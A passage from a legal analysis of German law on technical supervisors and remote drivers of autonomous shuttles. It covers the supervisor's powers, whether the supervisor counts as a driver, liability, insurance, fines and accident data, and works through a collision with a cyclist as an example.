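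The table gives a limit of one vehicle because a remote driver cannot steer two at once. The driver could, however, deliver a car-sharing vehicle to one customer and then take control of another across town. Under section 7 of the draft, the keeper also needs a sufficient number of remote drivers to obtain approval for an operating area. The AFGBV contains no comparable sentence about supervisors.

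The draft treats remote driving as an experiment. Each keeper must have independent researchers evaluate its effects on traffic and on the remote driver, with annual interim reports and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's approval. The authority may also require a safety driver in the vehicle. If keepers report properly, there may soon be more information about strain among Germany's remote drivers than among its technical supervisors.

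An operator might want one person to be both technical supervisor and remote driver. The vehicle would then presumably need approval under both sets of rules, and the person would have to meet the conditions for both roles. The draft leaves sections 1a to 1k of the Road Traffic Act unaffected, so a supervisor gains no right to steer just because remote driving is now legal. Press coverage has blurred the two roles. In *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars*, heise online described the new rules as covering "teleoperation by technical supervisors", although a technical supervisor's role under German law does not include driving the vehicle remotely.

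### Three powers close to the line

A supervisor who releases a manoeuvre only answers yes or no to the vehicle's request, much like a bystander who tells a driver that the road is clear. Unlike the driver, who can ignore the bystander, the shuttle cannot cross the solid line until the supervisor agrees.

Specifying a manoeuvre brings the supervisor closer to driving, especially when the instruction is detailed. A supervisor who tells a shuttle to go to the next lay-by leaves it to plan the path, as a passenger does when giving a taxi driver an address. Setting a series of points through the oncoming lane, as the engineers in DLR's seven-screen experiment did, is more like steering in advance. If the points were a metre apart and the supervisor could move them while the shuttle was travelling, the vehicle would have little left to plan.

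The Act doesn't limit how detailed a specified manoeuvre may be, as long as the vehicle checks it and carries it out itself. A workable test is whether the vehicle would brake or steer clear on its own if a cyclist appeared just after the supervisor sent the command. If it would, the vehicle is still performing the driving task. If it would need a new command from the control room, the supervisor is driving remotely and the operator needs a different approval. The KBA could apply this test when it examines a vehicle for the operating permit.

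Someone who takes over manually after a defect does drive the vehicle. This is compatible with the idea of supervision because the autonomous function is off and the person is at the vehicle, not in the control room. The same employee can work as a supervisor and shortly afterwards as a driver.

The rules are less clear for a defective shuttle that also has approval for remote driving. A remote driver could move it out of a junction much more quickly than somebody sent across town, but section 14(3) of the Ordinance and the six-metre limit in Annex 1 contain no exception for this. The ministry should clarify this before operators combine the two systems.

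### Is the supervisor a driver for a moment?

The German government's reasons for its bill provide some of the strongest support for the view that the supervisor briefly becomes a driver. The government divided the supervisor's duties into those that concern driving the vehicle (*Fahrzeugführung*) and those that don't. It put releasing manoeuvres and deactivating the vehicle in the first group, and contacting passengers and securing the traffic in the second.

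The supervisor also makes decisions that drivers normally make alone, such as whether to cross a solid line to get round a crashed car. The vehicle is not allowed to make that decision, so the supervisor does, and must hold a licence of the right class to be eligible. At the hearing in 2021, Marion Jungbluth of the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) described the supervisor as the person closest to the driving operation. She considered it a contradiction that the Road Traffic Act does not make the supervisor liable as it does a driver.

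Deciding about a manoeuvre is different from performing it, because the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering and the supervisor only authorises its plan. A paper published by the consultancy Rödl & Partner describes the supervisor's options as releasing, specifying and deactivating. According to the ministry's slides, the supervisor "is not a substitute for the driver".

The structure of the Road Traffic Act supports this reply. When parliament wants somebody who isn't steering to count as the driver, it writes a rule saying so. It did this in section 1a(4) for people who use a Level 3 system with their hands off the wheel, and in section 2(15) for driving instructors accompanying a learner who has no licence. Sections 1d to 1l contain no such rule for the technical supervisor. When the government adjusted the rules on the keeper's liability and insurance, it also assumed that a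 vehicle in autonomous operation has no driver.

The courts also define driving fairly narrowly. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice decided that an instructor sitting beside an advanced learner, with no reason to intervene, was not driving and so did not break the ban on using a phone at the wheel. That instructor had pedals within reach, whereas a supervisor is further from the controls.

Deactivation is a poor example of driving in any case, since nobody would call a passenger who switches off the driving function a driver.

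The reply is convincing under current law. The supervisor makes one decision that a driver would otherwise make, but under the Act a person is a driver because they control the vehicle, not because they make any decision about where it goes. The opposing view becomes stronger as the specified manoeuvres become more detailed, and it would be right about a supervisor who guided a shuttle metre by metre. The government's phrase about duties that concern driving is best read as a loose description of their subject, because taken literally it would contradict the government's own statement that these vehicles have no driver.

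The alcohol limit in section 24a of the Road Traffic Act and the phone ban in section 23 of the StVO apply to people who drive a vehicle. If the supervisor doesn't count as a driver, neither rule applies at the desk, and the keeper has to rely on workplace rules and the general requirement of reliability. A supervisor who has been drinking could endanger people by approving the wrong manoeuvre, so parliament should set an alcohol limit for the role instead of leaving it to employers.

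Bitkom (2024) complained that it is unclear whether the automated system or the technical supervisor has the same status as a driver when traffic rules address human drivers or require interaction with other road users. The answer is reasonably clear for the driving rules, because section 1e(2) number 2 requires the vehicle to obey them. The complaint is stronger for duties such as putting out a warning triangle.

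### The line in EU and UN rules

The EU's regulation on automated driving systems (2022/1426) makes much the same distinction. It provides for a "remote intervention operator", who may help a fully automated vehicle from outside while the system continues to perform the driving task. The regulation doesn't require a German engineering qualification, and a manufacturer needs such an operator only if its safety concept includes one.

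The UN regulation agreed in 2026 defines an automated driving system by its ability to perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, so a car that relies on a person steering it remotely falls outside the definition. But the regulation covers only the technical approval of vehicles. Each country still decides in its own traffic law whether someone must supervise automated vehicles and whether that person counts as a driver.

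## Who is liable for a supervisor's mistake

If a manoeuvre released by the technical supervisor injures someone, the vehicle's keeper normally has to pay, even if nobody made a mistake. The supervisor is not the driver, so the injured person must prove fault to hold the supervisor personally liable. The keeper's motor insurance must cover both of them against such claims, but it can't protect the supervisor from a criminal conviction.

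An injured party can claim compensation under the Road Traffic Act, product liability law or general tort law. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) treats all three together.

### The keeper's strict liability

Section 7(1) of the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires the keeper to pay compensation when the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures a person or damages property. The injured person doesn't have to show that the keeper, the supervisor or the software did anything wrong. The only general defence is force majeure, an exceptional event from outside the vehicle's operation, so it doesn't cover a careless release or a broken sensor.

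The keeper of a vehicle that can't go faster than 20 km/h normally isn't strictly liable. Many shuttles are slow, so section 8 number 1 makes an exception for vehicles in autonomous operation. The exception doesn't cover a slow shuttle that an assistant is moving by hand, so anyone the assistant hits with it would have to prove fault.

Section 12 caps the keeper's strict liability at €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property, twice the ordinary amounts. If a paid service injures more than eight of its passengers, the €10 million cap rises by €600,000 for each additional passenger, so the cap for 12 injured passengers would be €12.4 million. The keeper can't use ticket conditions to exclude or reduce its liability towards paying passengers.

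### The supervisor's liability for fault

Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB), a supervisor, like anyone else, must pay compensation for unlawfully injuring another person, intentionally or negligently. The injured person has to prove that the supervisor was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury.

The court would compare the supervisor with a careful person in the same position. Approving a manoeuvre while the camera image is frozen is careless, but missing a cyclist whom no camera showed generally isn't. The vehicle's final check doesn't excuse a careless approval, because the Act requires the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre separately. A supervisor can also be liable for doing nothing, for example if they leave a shuttle stopped just past a bend without calling for help and a car hits it.

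It is unsettled whether a supervisor's release makes it lawful to cross a solid line. If it doesn't, the injured person could cite the traffic violation itself as evidence of the supervisor's carelessness. If it does, which seems more sensible, the court would consider only how well the supervisor assessed the situation.

A driver is in a worse position than the supervisor because section 18(1) makes the driver liable unless the driver shows that they were not at fault. Section 18 applies only to the driver, so the supervisor does not face this presumption. A court could in theory extend it to the supervisor by analogy, but only if the Act had an unintended gap. Kleemann and Arzt noted in RAW that the 2021 reform also adapted sections 8, 12 and 19, which all concern liability. Parliament was therefore working on the liability rules and left section 18 unchanged, which suggests that any gap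 was intended. The government called the supervisor a "responsible person" in its Bundestag bill, but it was explaining why the role had to exist, not who is liable for accidents.

The presumption does apply to a supervisor or assistant who takes over manually, because that person is driving. The exception for slow vehicles limits the presumption just as it limits the keeper's liability.

Unlike the keeper's strict liability, the supervisor's liability for fault has no cap. Section 16 leaves liability under other laws untouched, so a supervisor could in principle owe more than €10 million.

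Kleemann and Arzt also found it unclear in what legal capacity the supervisor acts for the keeper. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability for a worker's wrongful act by showing that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. Under section 278, a party to a contract is liable for its helpers' fault as if it were its own, with no such defence. Which section applies probably depends on who was hurt. A passenger with a ticket has a contract with the operator and can rely on section 278, while a pedestrian has to use section 831. The difference matters mainly when the damage exceeds the caps on strict liability.

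### Insurance and the employer's claim

Since the 2021 reform, section 1 of the Compulsory Insurance Act (Pflichtversicherungsgesetz) has required the keeper's liability insurance to cover the technical supervisor as well. The vehicle can't be registered without motor liability insurance (section 11(2) number 3 of the Ordinance). The injured person can claim directly from the insurer, which pays even if the supervisor was grossly negligent, but not if the supervisor caused the harm intentionally.

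The duty to insure doesn't mention assistants, whom the Ordinance introduced a year later. An assistant who releases a manoeuvre does the supervisor's work, so there is a good argument that the cover extends to them. A prudent keeper would have the policy name them.

If the insurance doesn't cover the whole loss, the employer may want the supervisor to contribute. German labour courts limit such claims according to how careless the employee was:

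| Degree of fault | What the employee owes the employer |
|---|---|
| Slight negligence | Nothing |
| Ordinary negligence | A share, depending on the circumstances |
| Gross negligence | Usually the full amount, but courts may reduce it if it is far out of proportion to the salary |
| Intent | The full amount |

The employer has to prove that the supervisor was at fault. These limits on liability don't bind the injured person, who can still sue the supervisor for the full damages. The supervisor can then require the employer to cover the amount above the limits, although this claim is worth little if the employer is insolvent.

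A self-employed engineer who supervises vehicles for several operators generally can't rely on these limits and should negotiate similar ones in the contract. Private keepers who supervise their own vehicles have no employer. The consumer federation vzbv criticised the 2021 bill for unnecessarily including private keepers in the new rules.

### The manufacturer's share

A supervisor may make a reasonable decision based on bad information. If the vehicle showed the supervisor an old image as if it were live, or its final check missed a person in plain view, the vehicle may have been defective. The Product Liability Act of 1989 makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. The injured person still has to prove that the defect existed and caused the injury, which is hard without access to the software.

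EU Directive 2024/2853 makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, allows courts to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect in some cases where proof would be excessively difficult. Most of the first driverless shuttles will have been placed on the market before then, so both the old and new rules will matter for years.

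The KBA's operating permit may help a manufacturer show that its design met the official requirements, but it doesn't protect the manufacturer from liability. Number 14.1 of Annex 1 to the Ordinance leaves the safe execution of a manoeuvre to the driving function, so a manufacturer whose vehicle drove into a visible pedestrian can't defend itself simply by showing that the supervisor released the manoeuvre.

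If the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer are all liable, the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them, though the keeper's liability is capped. The three then divide the amount according to how much each contributed to the damage. In practice, the motor insurer will pay first and then decide whether a claim against the manufacturer is worth the cost of the experts.

### Criminal offences

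Several traffic offences apply only to people who drive, including drink-driving (section 316 of the Criminal Code, StGB), dangerous driving (section 315c StGB) and driving without a licence (section 21 of the Road Traffic Act). An assistant who releases a manoeuvre without the required licence therefore breaks the Ordinance but doesn't commit the offence of driving without a licence.

A person doesn't have to be the driver to commit negligent bodily injury (section 229 of the Criminal Code) or negligent killing (section 222). The first carries up to three years in prison or a fine, and the second up to five years or a fine. The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the supervisor was careless, could have foreseen the injury and would have prevented it by acting properly. The last point is often the hardest to prove. If the cyclist appeared only after the release, a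 more careful look at the screen might not have prevented the injury.

A supervisor who sees an injured person on the screen and doesn't call an ambulance could probably also commit the offence of failing to assist under section 323c. If managers knowingly leave one exhausted supervisor in charge of far too many vehicles, a prosecutor may ask whether they were negligent too.

A supervisor who is convicted could lose the job, because the authority looks at criminal records when it judges reliability. The court may also impose a driving ban of up to six months, and a supervisor needs a valid licence.

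### Administrative fines

Section 17 of the Ordinance, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lists the breaches that can lead to a fine of up to €2,000. They include running a vehicle without an operating permit or outside its approved area, withholding documents from the KBA, and activating a driving function without approval.

Section 17 lists no breaches of section 14, so it provides no fine for a supervisor who restarts a vehicle without investigating why it stopped, or for a keeper who appoints someone without the required degree. Breaching the supervisor's duties in section 1f(2) of the Road Traffic Act carries no fine either. The ordinary fines for crossing a solid line don't apply to supervisors, because they are for drivers.

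The authority can still revoke the approval for the operating area if the staff don't meet the requirements, which would hurt an operator far more than €2,000. But revocation is too severe for one missing log entry, and it penalises the keeper rather than the supervisor. A modest fine for supervisors who release a manoeuvre without assessing it would give authorities an option between issuing a warning and closing the service.

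### What the stored data can prove

Section 1g(2) of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, in accidents and near-accidents, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when operations are disrupted. Annex 2 to the Ordinance specifies the format. The record gives the time, to the second, of each release and each activation or deactivation of the driving function. It also includes the source, destination and transmission time of commands sent to the vehicle.

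An expert can use this data to establish that the release arrived at 14:03:12, that the shuttle moved off four seconds later and that the connection was slow. The expert can't establish what the supervisor saw, because Annex 2 leaves out the images and proposals that the vehicle sent to the control room. Annex 2 also leaves out the name of the person who gave the release, though the source of the command may show which desk it came from.

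The rules on access to the data contradict each other. Section 15(2) of the Ordinance reserves the data for the authorities, but section 1g(7) of the Act entitles third parties to information from the keeper if they need it to make or defend against a claim after an accident involving the vehicle. The Act takes precedence over the Ordinance, so an injured cyclist can ask for the data. The supervisor and the manufacturer probably can too, since each may have to defend against a claim.

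The keeper may have trouble answering because Number 13.2 of Annex 1 allows only the KBA and the authority to download data through the vehicle's diagnostic interface. Kleemann and Arzt had already pointed out that the keeper must store the data although the manufacturer decides which components and interfaces the vehicle has. Section 1g(3) requires the manufacturer to make storage possible, but keepers should check before buying a vehicle that they can also read and export the data.

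Section 1g doesn't specify how long the keeper must retain the data, so injured people have reason to request it early. The supervisor's report on the stop may be gone after six months, while the ordinary limitation period for a claim is three years.

### A cyclist behind a delivery van

Suppose a supervisor lets a shuttle cross a solid line to pass a delivery van that hides part of the oncoming lane. A cyclist comes out from behind the van, collides with the shuttle and breaks a leg. Treatment, lost pay and compensation for pain come to €80,000. Experts later find that the shuttle's sensors detected the cyclist in time, but its software misclassified the cyclist as a road sign.

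| Party | Possible liability | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Strict liability under section 7(1) | Liable for the full €80,000; the insurer pays |
| Supervisor | Negligence under section 823(1) of the Civil Code | Liable if the cyclist proves that the hidden part of the lane was obvious on the screen; the same insurance pays |
| Manufacturer | Defective product | Probably liable, because the final check failed |
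| Keeper of the van | Strict liability, if blocking the lane counts as operating the van | May have to bear a share |
| Cyclist | Contributory fault under section 9 | Receives less if, for example, they were riding without lights in the dark |

If a court divided the loss equally between the keeper's side and the manufacturer, the insurer would pay the cyclist €80,000 and recover €40,000 from the manufacturer. The supervisor would pay nothing, even if found negligent. The cyclist could get the money from the keeper without proving what was on the screen.

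The criminal case, however, would depend on the images the supervisor saw. If nobody saved them and the supervisor remembers a clear lane, a court would probably have to acquit.

### Personal risk for a decision shaped by the vehicle

It can seem unfair to hold the supervisor, an employee, personally responsible for a decision that depends on cameras, proposals and displays the manufacturer designed. The DLR experiments showed how strongly the display affects the quality of a decision.

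The supervisor is liable only if the injured person proves fault, and the standard is what a careful person would have done with the same information. Even then, the insurance normally pays. A supervisor who can't see enough may decline the manoeuvre.

This answers the financial part of the criticism well. It is less convincing about criminal law, because insurance can't protect a supervisor from a criminal sentence, and an investigation can be a heavy burden even if it ends without charges. Letting a company hold the role wouldn't remove this risk, because the employee who released the manoeuvre could still be prosecuted for negligence.

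Better records would help more, because the present lack of images can protect a careless supervisor from a claim and leave a careful one unable to show that the screen was misleading. The vehicle or the control room could save the last 30 seconds of what the supervisor saw before each release and delete the recording after a few weeks if no accident occurred. Parliament would have to add this to the list in section 1g(1) to make it compulsory, because number 13 of Annex 1 treats the present list as exhaustive for the vehicle's data store.
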